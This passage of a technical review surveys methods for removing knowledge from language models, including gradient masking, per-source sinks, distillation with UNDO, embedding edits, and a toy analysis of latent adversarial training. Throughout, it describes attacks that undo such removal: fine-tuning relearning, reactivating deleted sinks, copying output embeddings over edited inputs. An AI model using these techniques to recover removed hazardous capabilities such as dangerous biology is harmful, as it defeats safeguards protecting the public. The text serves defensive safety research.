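*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) introduced a stricter version of gradient routing called selective gradient masking (SGTM). Gradient routing blocks gradients at activations, which also changes the gradients that reach other weights, and it still lets forget text update some weights outside the reserved region. SGTM computes all the gradients normally, then discards those for weights that the text must not change.

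The main experiment removed biology from a model with 254 million parameters, trained on English Wikipedia. In each block of the transformer, Shilov and colleagues reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons. Each article then followed one of three rules:

| Training text | Prediction | Weights updated |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | Normal | Reserved weights only |
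| Labelled as something else (10% of the other text) | Reserved weights set to zero | All other weights |
| Unlabelled (the remaining 90%) | Normal | All weights |

The second rule trains the model to work without the reserved weights, so that deleting them later does less harm. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. Unlike the edge masks on GPT-2, this deletion is part of the stored model.

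Shilov and colleagues compared SGTM with RMU and two data filters. The weak filter dropped articles labelled as biology, and the strict filter also dropped those labelled as medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. The attack fine-tuned every weight on equal amounts of biology and other text until the model predicted biology as well as one trained on all of Wikipedia.

| | Fine-tuning steps needed | Biology tokens needed |
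|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

Biology made up 3.7% of the 3.7 billion training tokens, or about 137 million. An attacker who needs 92 million tokens is using two thirds as much biology text as the original training did, and is mostly teaching the model the subject again. No unlearning method can prevent that, so matching the filtered models is about the best possible result.

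SGTM's small advantage over the weak filter may reflect a slightly worse model. Its loss on general text was higher than that of either filtered model, and a weaker model may take longer to learn anything. To check this, Shilov and colleagues stopped training filtered models early, when their general loss matched SGTM's, and then attacked them. In the later stages of the attack, SGTM recovered at the same rate as the weakly filtered model, still far more slowly than RMU.

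Another experiment measured how much SGTM depends on complete labels, using a 64-million-parameter model trained on stories in English and Spanish. 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, was left unlabelled. After deletion, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, which is 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. This leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. But Spanish and English have largely different vocabularies, which probably makes them easier to separate than biology and medicine.

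All these models are far too small to get meaningful scores on WMDP. The results show that SGTM can make a subject slow to relearn, but not that it would remove a dangerous capability from a model large enough to have one.

### A separate region for every source

SGTM reserves one region for one subject, which is impractical if a developer might later have to remove any of a million documents. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) describes a design called NULLs that lets many sources share the same pool of neurons. Each MLP layer has a backbone of neurons that are always active and a pool of "sink" neurons that are mostly off. The name of a source determines a random selection of sinks, and only those sinks are active when the model trains on that source. In a model trained on about six million Wikipedia articles, each layer had 500 backbone neurons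 and 8,000 sinks, with 100 sinks active for each article.

A fact that appears in only one article tends to be stored in that article's sinks. The backbone trains on every article, so updates from other articles keep interfering with what it has learned about the fact. Each sink is active for only about one article in 80, so it meets less interference and learns the fact sooner. The prediction error then falls, which leaves little gradient for the backbone to learn the fact from. Facts that appear in many articles accumulate in the backbone.

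To unlearn a source, the developer stops activating its sinks. In the Wikipedia model, this removed facts found only in the chosen article and left facts shared with other articles almost unchanged, a result similar to retraining without the article. NPO and gradient ascent damaged both kinds of fact at similar rates.

Ghosal and colleagues tested relearning on a billion-parameter model trained on web text and the seven Harry Potter books. They fine-tuned on part of the books and measured the loss on another part. NPO, applied to a standard transformer, lost its effect within 10 steps. The NULLs model, with its Harry Potter sinks switched off, relearned at nearly the same rate as a model that had never seen the books.

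This test leaves out an easier attack, which is to turn the Harry Potter sinks back on. Ghosal and colleagues turned them off by activating the sinks of the most similar source instead, so the Harry Potter sinks are still in the weights, and anyone with the weights and the code could reactivate them. Before an open-weight release, the developer would have to delete them, which is possible but also affects other sources. In the Wikipedia model, two articles share on average 1.25 of their 100 sinks per layer, so deleting one article's sinks does little harm to the others. After about 55 such deletions, though, half the pool of sinks would be gone.

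NULLs showed no loss of general ability, averaging 0.560 on four benchmarks compared with 0.555 for a standard transformer of the same size. But the models were fairly weak and scored little better than guessing on one of the four, so a small loss could have gone unnoticed.

*Learn to be Unlearned* (2026) takes an approach between these two. It clusters the training data by meaning, without labels, and divides the weights into separate blocks. A small router assigns the main update from each cluster to a block, but every block still contributes to predictions. To forget a sample, the developer runs an existing unlearning method on the relevant block alone. On TOFU and on MUSE, another unlearning benchmark, this reportedly damages the rest of the model less than existing methods do, with about the same amount of forgetting.

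### Does separation help ordinary unlearning?

Researchers have long suspected that unlearning does more damage when the forget and retain data are entangled, meaning that they share internal structure in the model. *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (2024) found that unlearning was harder when the two were closer in the model's representations, and *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) reports a similar pattern for image generators. But comparing different datasets can't isolate the effect of entanglement, because the datasets may differ in other ways.

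Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, kept the data and the unlearning methods fixed and changed the model. They trained six models with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia, using SGTM for the last 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100% of the steps and ordinary training before that. They did not delete the reserved weights. More SGTM produced more separation between biology and other text in the final layer on all three distance measures, with the biggest change between 40% and 60%.

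They then unlearned biology from every model and compared how much the loss on retained text had risen when the loss on biology had risen by 0.4. With a weighted form of gradient ascent, the retained-text loss rose about a quarter as much in the most separated models as in the ordinary model. The ratio was about the same with RMU, though the increase was tiny even in the ordinary model, and the model with only 20% SGTM did about as well as the most separated ones. The third method, weight divergence regularization, fine-tunes on retained text while pushing the weights away from their original values. With this method, the increase was only 1.3 times smaller in the most separated models than in the ordinary one, and the error ranges overlapped.

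This is good evidence that a subject is easier to remove cleanly from a model trained to keep subjects apart. It is less certain that reduced entanglement is the cause, because SGTM also concentrates biology knowledge in the reserved weights. The models therefore differ in where they store that knowledge as well as in how much it overlaps with everything else. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that their training may have changed other properties too.

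The experiments also did not test relearning. Less damage to retained capabilities could help indirectly, by letting a developer unlearn more aggressively, but the forgotten biology might still return just as quickly. Weight divergence regularization is the only one of the three methods whose designers proposed it as a defence against relearning, and it gained the least from separation. This is a reason for caution about combining separation with defences against relearning, although results from one small model family are not conclusive.

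### Concentrating a circuit after training

Most developers start with a model that has already gone through ordinary training. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, tries to reorganise such a model so that a behaviour depends on fewer edges. Each round has four steps:

1. Rank the remaining edges by their estimated effect on the behaviour.
2. Close the weakest 30%. A closed edge carries the signal from a matched prompt that has a different answer.
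3. Train a LoRA adapter until the model, using only the remaining edges, closely reproduces the original model's predictions.
4. Keep the cut if accuracy on the behaviour and prediction of other text stay within 5% limits. Otherwise, restore the edges and try a smaller cut.

Senthil Kumar tested four behaviours in eight models with up to four billion parameters. In 30 of 32 cases, the condensed circuits were smaller than those found by the best search of an unmodified model, by a factor of 8.1 on average. One behaviour was choosing the right name to complete a sentence about one person giving something to another. Cutting the condensed circuit, with all other edges open, lowered accuracy from 0.99 to 0.52, where chance was 0.50. Cutting the same number of random edges left accuracy at 0.98.

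Cutting a circuit found in the unmodified model might have worked as well as cutting the condensed one, so a comparison with random edges doesn't show that condensing made the cut more effective. Tests on single edges are more informative. In condensed circuits with at most eight edges, removing any one edge lowered accuracy by at least 0.05. In circuits of similar accuracy from unmodified models, typically no single edge had that effect. In larger condensed circuits, the typical share of edges that mattered individually was only 2.5% to 15%, depending on the behaviour.

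Senthil Kumar developed the method for interpretability, and there are several obstacles to using it for unlearning. It needs pairs of prompts with the same form but different answers, which are easy to write for grammar but much harder for a body of knowledge. The edge cuts exist only while the model runs. Training changes only the adapter, so the original weights remain underneath it with everything they stored. The process typically raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 9% on text it had not used as a check.

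### Distillation into fresh weights

Another option is to discard the old weights through distillation, in which a new "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a "teacher". *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) argues that a student of an unlearned model will copy the teacher's behavior but not the capabilities the teacher merely suppresses.

They first tested the best that training on outputs can achieve. They trained one model with 100 million parameters on English and Korean, and another, the oracle, on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the oracle on both languages until their predictions were almost identical. An unlearning method that works on outputs could hardly do better. Yet when they fine-tuned both models on Korean, the bilingual one learned it much faster. A randomly initialized model trained on the same oracle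 outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle. They found the same pattern in arithmetic, where the skills to forget were multiplication and division.

The two students behaved alike before the attack, so the difference must come from what remained in the old weights. This is unusually direct evidence that a model can show no sign of a capability and still be close to regaining it.

Developers have no oracle in practice, so Lee and colleagues used unlearned models as teachers. Distilling them into fresh student models slowed relearning for all three unlearning methods they tried, in some cases to nearly the rate of a model trained on filtered data. The weakest result came from RMU on arithmetic, where the teacher had lost many of the skills it should have kept.

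Training a student from scratch is expensive, so they also developed a cheaper version called UNDO. It damages the unlearned model's weights and then repairs them by distillation:

$$\theta_{\text{perturbed}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N$$

*N* is random noise of the kind used to initialise a new network, α sets how much of the old model to erase, and β scales the noise. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, every weight shrinks to 40% of its value and gains noise at 6% of the usual initialisation scale. Lee and colleagues found that α mattered much more than β, so most of the benefit seems to come from shrinking the old weights.

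More damage made the model more robust to relearning but took longer to repair. On the language task, robustness rose roughly in line with compute, and even α = 0.2 helped noticeably. Arithmetic needed an α of at least 0.55. At the strongest setting, UNDO matched the robustness of retraining on perfectly filtered data while using 60–80% of the compute. Sharpness-aware unlearning and RepNoise lost much of their effect over 500 steps of relearning, while UNDO held up better.

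The advantage was smaller on Gemma-2-2B, a realistic model with about two billion parameters. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to it by shrinking each weight by a quarter and adding no noise. This slowed relearning of the WMDP material, but the model scored 4.88% lower on MMLU, and other methods achieved a similar balance between robustness and general ability. Lee and colleagues attribute the weaker result to the short repair, which used only 0.015% as much text as the original training. That is plausible, but the strongest results still come from small models and simple tasks.

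### Cost, labels and unforeseen dangers

The extra compute needed to make a capability separable depends mainly on when the developer decides to do it. SGTM slows training on general knowledge by 5% or 6% (Shilov and colleagues give both figures). Using SGTM on an existing model means training it again. UNDO takes 60–80% as much compute as retraining, which is still a lot. Lee and colleagues point out that companies often distil large models into smaller ones anyway, to make them cheaper to run. A company that unlearns before distilling would then get the extra robustness with little more compute than the unlearning itself requires.

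Labelling is a problem for any method that sorts the training data. Shilov and colleagues cite a classifier for hazardous biology that catches 98% of the relevant text, but more than half of what it flags is harmless, and using it as a filter would remove over 8% of the training data. With SGTM, a developer can label only the clear cases and rely on absorption to handle many of the others. UNDO needs far fewer labels, covering about 0.01% of the training data, because the student learns from the teacher's outputs on unlabelled text.

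Unforeseen dangers are the hardest case for methods that act during training. A developer who reserves weights for virology and later discovers that the model is also dangerous in chemistry has no chemistry region to delete. NULLs covers more possibilities because every source has its own sinks, but Ghosal and colleagues leave open how to handle a removal request that doesn't match one of the original sources. The design may also suit copyright better than safety, since dangerous knowledge that appears in many sources would tend to be stored in the backbone. Group lasso needs no list of dangers, but it also removes harmless skills. Distillation lets a developer respond to a danger discovered after training if the original weights are not already public.

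Even with perfect separation, a model could regain some of the removed capability. Cloud and colleagues note that general biology includes much of the knowledge needed to make a biological weapon, so a model might infer some of what was removed from what it keeps. An attacker could also put the missing information in the prompt, and Shilov and colleagues expect SGTM to be as vulnerable to this as data filtering is.

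## Does the model rebuild or bypass what was cut?

When training has not separated one subject from another, a cut can fail in three ways. Other components may compensate immediately. Fine-tuning may rebuild the lost function in the remaining components. Or the developer may have missed a place where the model stores the knowledge.

These failures call for different responses. Immediate compensation shows up in an ordinary test after the cut, so the developer can cut more. A better search might find an overlooked store of the knowledge. Rebuilding is harder to prevent because it can happen even after the developer has found and destroyed every component involved.

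### Compensation without training

When researchers ablate a component that seems important, the output often changes less than they expect. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in a 32-layer language model with seven billion parameters. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport a named player played. They replaced the output of one layer at a time with that layer's output on a different prompt, and tracked the logit of the model's preferred answer, the score the model converts into a probability.

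In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more to the answer. Some late MLP layers, which normally push down the leading answer, also pushed it down less once the ablated layer stopped promoting it. Together, these two effects restored about 70% of the lost logit for ablations in the middle of the network.

The difference between these two responses matters for unlearning because an attention layer that takes over may have its own route to the fact. An MLP layer that suppresses the answer less is only responding to a weaker signal, so it does not need a second copy of the fact. At layer 23, where compensation was most predictable, almost all of it came from the MLP layers.

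The model in this experiment was trained without dropout, so something else must have caused it to keep backups. Earlier researchers had blamed dropout because it randomly switches off parts of a network during training, which might teach the network not to rely on any one part.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked at single attention heads in several families of models, using ordinary text instead of factual prompts. They define self-repair as

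$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit after the ablation, and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect, the amount that the head itself adds to that logit. If a head adds 0.5 and the logit falls by only 0.2 without it, the rest of the model has restored 0.3.

Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was partial and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the logit ended up higher than before the ablation.

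Possibly 30% of the repair came from normalisation, which involves no backup component at all. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a factor proportional to its length. Removing a head's output usually shortens the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything left in the stream counts for more. If the factor is *S* before the ablation and *S′* after it, and no other component responds, then

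$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10, the ablated head had added 0.5, and *S*/*S′* is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31, so a 2% change in scale offsets more than a third of the loss. The effect depends on the type of ablation. For one head that Rushing and Nanda examined, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been adding to it.

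Self-repair is a bigger problem for choosing cuts than for testing them. Any accuracy score taken after a cut already reflects any compensation by the remaining components. Learned edge masks, like those Li and colleagues trained on GPT-2, also account for it, because their training loss is computed on the ablated model. But a developer who ranks components by ablating them one at a time will give a low score to any component with a good backup, and may leave it in place. McGrath and colleagues warn about this problem in automated circuit searches.

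Neither study fine-tuned a model after ablating it. Self-repair can explain why a small ablation causes little forgetting, but the idea that a partly active backup would also speed up relearning is only a guess.

### Rebuilding in the surviving neurons

Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, fine-tuned small language models to label the names of people, places, organisations and other entities. They ranked every neuron by how differently it responded to location names and to other words, pruned the top half by setting their weights to zero, and retrained the models on the same task. The results below are F1 scores, which combine the share of names found with the share of labels that were right. For the control in the last row, they pruned the same number of neurons at random.

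| | Before pruning | After pruning | After 2 passes of retraining | After 8 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, location neurons | 0.937 | 0.034 | 0.915 | 0.928 |
| DistilGPT2, location neurons | 0.434 | 0.385 | 0.454 | 0.507 |
| DistilGPT2, random neurons | 0.443 | 0.219 | 0.330 | 0.453 |

DistilBERT lost nearly all its performance on the task after pruning, then regained nearly all of it within two passes through the data. But the original fine-tuning took only three passes, so the pruned model did not relearn the task much faster than the intact model had learned it. The retraining data also covered the same skill that the pruning had removed. The experiment shows that half the network is enough to perform the task, but it can't show how much of the task survived the pruning.

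The DistilGPT2 results are less encouraging for targeted pruning. Removing the neurons most responsive to location names did less damage than removing random ones, and the model recovered sooner. In that model, ranking neurons by responsiveness evidently did not identify the ones the task depended on.

Lo and colleagues also looked at where the concept returned. Before pruning, DistilBERT's last layer had the largest share of the neurons most responsive to location names, at 22%. After pruning and retraining, its share fell to 9%, and layer 4 had the largest share, at 20%. In DistilGPT2, the peak moved from the last layer to the one before it, and in a 12-layer GPT-2 the concept spread fairly evenly across the layers. Some of this shift follows from the design, because pruning had removed the most responsive neurons, many of them in late layers, and left the least responsive ones there.

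The neurons that took over had often already responded to something similar. One DistilBERT neuron that originally responded to words such as "Egyptian" and "Bronze" also responded to "Maltese", "Palestinian" and "Damascus" after retraining. Lo and colleagues describe such neurons as primed for relearning, though they caution that the relationship is loose. If it holds for larger models, it is a problem for developers who want to remove virology and keep the rest of biology, because the neurons they must keep are the ones best placed to relearn virology.

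They suggest editing a model repeatedly during retraining, so that the concept can't settle in earlier layers. A company could do this when it fine-tunes its own model, but it can't make an attacker do the same.

These results seem to conflict with those of Michaud and colleagues, whose pruned networks did not regain a combined parity skill. The results probably differ because a model can easily learn location names, but not combined parity, from labelled examples. Destroying a mechanism protects a model only to the extent that the attacker's data can't teach the model the same ability again. Much factual knowledge is probably closer to location names than to combined parity, if the attacker has the facts.

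### Knowledge in the token embeddings

An attacker who doesn't have the erased facts has to recover them from whatever the developer failed to remove from the model. Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) argue in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* that most erasure methods miss the embedding layer, the table that converts each token into the vector that enters the residual stream. Their method, EMBER, edits that table and can be combined with methods that change the MLP layers.

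To erase a concept such as Harry Potter, EMBER takes the tokens from 300 sentences about the concept and 300 general sentences. It approximates each token's embedding $e_t$ as a weighted sum of shared features $z_i$:

$$e_t = \sum_i Y_{i,t}\, z_i + \varepsilon_t$$

where $Y_{i,t}$ is the amount of feature *i* in token *t* and $\varepsilon_t$ is the part that the features don't explain. Each feature can appear in only 1% of the tokens. EMBER keeps the features that are concentrated in tokens found only in the concept sentences, and a language model checks that they match the concept. If *F* is the final set of features, the edit is

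$$e_t \leftarrow e_t - \delta \sum_{i \in F} Y_{i,t}\, z_i$$

With δ = 1, this subtracts exactly the estimated contribution of the concept. At most 0.14% of the vocabulary changes.

Suslik and colleagues tested 18 concepts with four-option questions. They combined EMBER with each of RMU, CRISP and their own method, SNMF, which finds features in the MLP activations and removes the matching directions from the MLP weights. The relearning attack fine-tuned every weight for two passes on paragraphs about the concept that did not directly answer the test questions. The results below are accuracy in per cent.

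| | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama after relearning | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 84.4 | – | 73.3 | – |
| RMU | 22.8 | 70 | 43.4 | 56 |
| RMU with EMBER | 22.2 | 47 | 29.9 | 47 |
| CRISP | 36.9 | 76 | 32.9 | 55 |
| CRISP with EMBER | 26.9 | 52 | 29.2 | 42 |
| SNMF with EMBER | 29.1 | 35 | 37.7 | about 44 |

The clearest comparison is RMU on Llama, because the models with and without EMBER started within a point of each other. Relearning raised accuracy by about 47 points without EMBER and 25 with it. On Gemma, RMU with EMBER also finished lower, but only because it had started lower. Its accuracy rose by 17 points, compared with 13 for RMU alone.

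SNMF with EMBER regained the least accuracy after relearning, though most of this robustness seems to come from SNMF. On a subset of five concepts, relearning raised Llama's accuracy by about 9 points both after SNMF alone (from 45.0% to 54.2%) and after SNMF with EMBER (from 31.9% to 40.8%), while accuracy after RMU started lower, at 23.0%, but rose to 67.9%.

This is some of the best evidence that a structured edit can outlast ordinary unlearning, but the attack used only one learning rate and stopped after two passes. Suslik and colleagues show that recovery had levelled off by then for RMU and CRISP, but don't show the same for SNMF, where recovery might have kept rising. SNMF also did some general damage, lowering Llama's accuracy on neighbouring topics from 92.4% to 75.1% and its MMLU score from 65.0% to 58.7% before relearning.

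The edited embeddings may not have contained the facts. A model can look up a fact about Harry Potter only after recognising the name, so damaging the name's embedding could block access to facts that later layers still store. Several details fit this explanation. When asked who the main character in Harry Potter was, an edited Gemma model asked for more context. Forgetting kept improving as δ rose to around 50, far beyond the value that would subtract the concept once. Suslik and colleagues also expect the concept to remain available through tokens in other languages. Ren and colleagues classify a related technique, corrupting the input embeddings of forgotten tokens, as suppression.

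The direction of EMBER's edit matters, whatever the edit removes. EMBER alone lowered Llama's accuracy to 45.8%, while random noise in the same embeddings, scaled to the size of EMBER's edits, lowered it only to 76.9%. So the evidence supports the claim that MLP edits leave something in the embeddings that helps relearning, but this could be a means of reaching the facts rather than the facts themselves.

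On some models, an attacker could also undo the edit without any training. Gemma uses the same table to read tokens and to score them as outputs. EMBER edits only the input side, because changes to the output side badly damaged the model's writing, so an attacker could copy the intact output table over the edited input table. Llama-3.1-8B uses separate tables, so this attack does not apply.

Suslik and colleagues also added sharpness-aware minimisation to RMU and CRISP, but accuracy after relearning changed by only about one point. They attribute the small effect to how few weights those methods can change, since sharpness-aware training helps more when more weights can change.

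### Located and random components

If a model can compensate, rebuild and store knowledge in unexpected places, locating a behaviour may not help much in changing it. In model editing, *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found that the layers where causal tracing locates a fact are not reliably the best layers to edit.

In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) extend the doubt to fine-tuning and unlearning. They divide a model into its weight matrices, find the 800 that matter most for a task by intervening on the connections between them, and train only those. As controls, they train 800 random matrices with the same balance between attention and MLP, and they train the whole model.

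The two unlearned tasks were the WMDP biology questions and induction, the skill of completing a name that has already appeared in the text. The task to keep was a set of science questions. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Matrices trained | Biology | Science questions | Induction | Science questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 31.5 | 46.7 | 12.7 | 32.4 |
| 800 random | 28.4 | 44.1 | 4.8 | 35.9 |
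| 800 located | 26.4 | 45.7 | 4.5 | 36.7 |

Training fewer matrices improved forgetting on both tasks, but choosing them by their role in the task added only 2.0 points on biology and 0.3 on induction. Chen and colleagues suggest that restricting the update simplifies the optimisation, whichever matrices remain trainable.

### Circuits that move during training

Their explanation for the weak effect of localisation is that a circuit found before training goes out of date. To measure this, they add up the changes in the effect of every edge:

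$$\text{CD} = \sum_{e} \left| I_e(\theta) - I_e(\theta') \right|$$

Here $I_e$ is how much intervening on edge *e* changes the output, and θ and θ′ are the weights before and after training. The scaled result is called circuit distance. It resembles the numerator of CAD, the measure from the MANSU paper, and likewise can't distinguish a weakened circuit from a strengthened one.

Circuits moved in every task, even on examples that the model had answered perfectly before training. Attention components generally moved more than MLP components. When Chen and colleagues unlearned biology by training every matrix, the attention components moved a distance of 0.84 and the MLP components 0.57. When they trained only the located matrices, which was meant to keep the change local, these distances rose to 1.05 and 0.74.

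In a further experiment on arithmetic, they fine-tuned a model without restricting which matrices were trained, located the circuit afterwards, and used it to choose which matrices to train in a new run from the original starting point. This worked better than using the circuit found before fine-tuning. The experiment is more useful as a test of the explanation than as a method, since the developer has to train the model once just to find out which matrices to train.

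Another of their experiments gives weaker support, because accuracy on the target task stayed between 0.71 and 0.76 at every circuit size they tried, whether they chose the matrices by localisation or at random. They still claim that localisation beats random choice once the circuit includes 3,000 to 3,500 matrices, or nearly 80% of the total.

Their results still matter for adversarial training after a circuit is cut. This training changes the weights over many steps, so the behaviour may come to depend on pathways that the original mask did not cut. Locating the circuit again at intervals would address this but take more compute. The problem should be milder for facts than for skills, because facts depend more on MLP layers. An attacker's fine-tuning can presumably move circuits too, so the model could relearn the behaviour without restoring what was originally cut.

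### Why the studies disagree

Guo and colleagues and Sadhu and colleagues both report that location matters. The former favour editing the fact-lookup layers, and the latter found that their method, MANSU, outperformed a version with random layers. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as localisation. Causal tracing and the circuit search in *Navigating by Old Maps* are both forms of output tracing, which Guo and colleagues also found unreliable. The negative results therefore don't contradict Guo and colleagues' findings, but they are relevant to MANSU, which also relies on output tracing.

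The random controls also differ in ways that affect their performance. If 3,000 to 3,500 matrices are nearly 80% of the total, then 800 are about a fifth. A random fifth, scattered through the network, will probably include some matrices that can influence almost any behaviour. MANSU's control concentrated its changes in five random MLP layers, which could easily miss the relevant part of the network or damage something important, so a located set should have a larger advantage over that control.

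The choice of task matters too. Chen and colleagues argue that localisation looks effective in unlearning research because researchers mostly test it on facts, whose MLP circuits stay fairly stable. The gap is larger on biology than on induction, which fits this argument, but a two-point difference is weak evidence.

The choice of measure may matter most. The advantage of targeting fact lookup was clearest when Guo and colleagues changed the question format, and a comparison based on one accuracy score can easily miss that kind of effect. Theirs was the only one of these three studies to test relearning, and in that test random components did nearly as well.

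## Does resistance to activation attacks carry over to fine-tuning?

Latent adversarial training (LAT) trains a model to withstand changes to its activations, but a model that resists those may not resist the changes to its weights that relearning makes. The doubts about location would matter less if LAT alone made models resist relearning.

### An illustration with two weights

A made-up network with one input and two weights shows the difference. The input *x* passes through the first weight, and the result passes through the second:

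$$h = a\,x, \qquad y = b\,h = b\,a\,x$$

Let *x* = 1 stand for a question and *y* = 1 for the correct answer. The original model has *a* = *b* = 1, so it answers correctly. Unlearning has to reduce *y* to 0.

With LAT, the developer trains against an attacker who can add a perturbation δ, of size at most ε, to the middle value *h*. The output becomes *b*(*a* + δ), whose largest possible size is |*b*|(|*a*| + ε). This is zero only when *b* = 0. The first weight, *a*, can then take any value, so suppose it stays at 1. If the developer instead cuts the signal at its source, *a* becomes 0 and *b* stays at 1.

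An activation attack that adds δ = 1 restores the answer in the cut model, but no perturbation restores it in the model trained with LAT.

Now let the attacker fine-tune on the correct answer, with half the squared error as the loss. Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with vanishingly small steps, the weights change at the rates

$$\frac{da}{dt} = b\,(1-ab), \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = a\,(1-ab)$$

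Each weight moves at a speed set by the other one, so a single surviving weight is enough to start relearning. Combining the two rates gives the speed of the output:

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = (a^2+b^2)(1-y)$$

The difference *a*² − *b*² stays constant, because both squares grow at the same rate. From (0, 1) or (1, 0) that difference has size 1, which makes *a*² + *b*² equal to $\sqrt{1+4y^2}$. The time for the output to reach 0.81 is then

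$$t = \int_0^{0.81} \frac{dy}{(1-y)\sqrt{1+4y^2}} \approx 1.2$$

If both weights start at 0.01, the difference is 0 and the speed is 2*y*(1 − *y*). Starting from *y* = 0.0001, the same recovery takes

$$t = \tfrac12 \ln\frac{0.81/0.19}{0.0001/0.9999} \approx 5.3$$

If both weights are exactly zero, both rates are zero and the output never moves.

| *a* | *b* | Highest output with δ up to 1 | Time to relearn to 0.81 |
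|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 5.3 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | never |

The model trained with LAT resists the activation attack and the cut model doesn't, yet they relearn at exactly the same speed.

The example also gives a reason to combine the two methods. After a cut removes one weight, the output is already 0, so ordinary unlearning doesn't change the other weight, *b*. LAT adds a perturbation that makes the output *b*δ, and training against it shrinks *b*. However, the gain is modest unless both weights reach exactly zero, because making both ten times smaller adds only 2.3 units of time.

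Under held-out relearning, cutting at the source protects facts outside the attacker's data better than LAT does when the facts share their later components. Suppose two facts have their own first weights, *a*₁ and *a*₂, but share the later weight *b*. After LAT, *b* is 0 and both first weights are still 1. If an attacker fine-tunes on the first fact alone, *b* eventually rises to about 0.79, which raises the answer to the second fact to 0.79 as well. If the developer had cut both sources instead, *a*₂ and the second answer would still be 0 after the attack.

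### Why real networks are harder to protect

A real network has many parallel paths from input to output, so even if one path is exactly zero, the attacker can train another. Small leftover weights also add up. With 100 parallel paths, each with both weights at 0.01, relearning to 0.81 takes 3.0 units of time instead of 5.3.

Exact zeros are also fragile, because an attacker can add a little noise to the weights before fine-tuning. Weights that would otherwise never move then move, though slowly at first. An optimiser such as AdamW, which scales up small gradients, would shorten this slow start.

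The attacker can also add new weights. A LoRA adapter normally starts with one matrix random and the other at zero, much like the pair (1, 0). In the two-weight network, separate adapters on *a* and *b* wouldn't help if both weights were zero, because each correction would still be multiplied by a zero. An adapter running directly from input to output would let the network relearn quickly, though. In a transformer, signals can go around any component through the residual stream, so an adapter elsewhere may be able to bypass the zeroed part.

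### Activation and fine-tuning attacks on the same models

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, tested the same unlearned models against both activation attacks and fine-tuning. They used eight methods to remove hazardous biology knowledge from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and saved eight versions of the model during each run, which gave 65 models with the addition of one published model. They tested each model against five prompt attacks and six attacks that tampered with the model itself. The latent attack, one of these six, searched for a single bounded perturbation at layer 5 that would work on every question. Others fine-tuned the model, either with LoRA or by updating all the weights.

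There is only weak evidence that the models that resisted the latent attack also resisted fine-tuning. The success of different prompt attacks was strongly correlated (0.78 to 0.97), but tampering attacks generally correlated less with one another. Three statistical patterns explained 89% of the variation in attack success, which suggests that the attacks have something in common. However, the strongest pattern appeared to separate fine-tuning on biology from all the other attacks. Latent attacks better predicted what a prompt could recover.

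On 64 of the 65 models, the better of LoRA and full fine-tuning also recovered at least as much unlearned knowledge as the best prompt attack. The results below show accuracy on the WMDP biology questions and a separate score for the quality of long answers.

| | Before attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
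| RMU | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| RMU with LAT | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Representation rerouting | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| TAR | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.12 |

Representation rerouting trains the model to send its activations on unwanted text in a new direction. It resisted prompt attacks almost perfectly but lost nearly all its effect under tampering. TAR resisted tampering far better, but the model it produced could barely write fluently.

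LAT made no visible difference to how much the model regained. The best tampering attack raised accuracy by 31 points without LAT and 32 with it. Sheshadri and colleagues' relearning test also showed nearly equal rises, but their LAT models started lower and so finished lower, whereas this one started and finished higher. The comparison covers only one model with LAT and one without, each chosen for its scores before any attack, so a better-tuned LAT run might have done better. AGT-AO's slower relearning is some evidence that resistance does carry over, though only on freshly taught facts.

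One attack fine-tuned for a single step on 64 passages of harmless biology and raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight unlearning methods. One step on harmless text can hardly teach a model that much about dangerous biology, so most of the knowledge must have survived unlearning. Che and colleagues say all their fine-tuning attacks took at most 16 steps, but their list of settings includes some with 25 or 50. This discrepancy does not affect the single-step result.

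### Distance from the original weights

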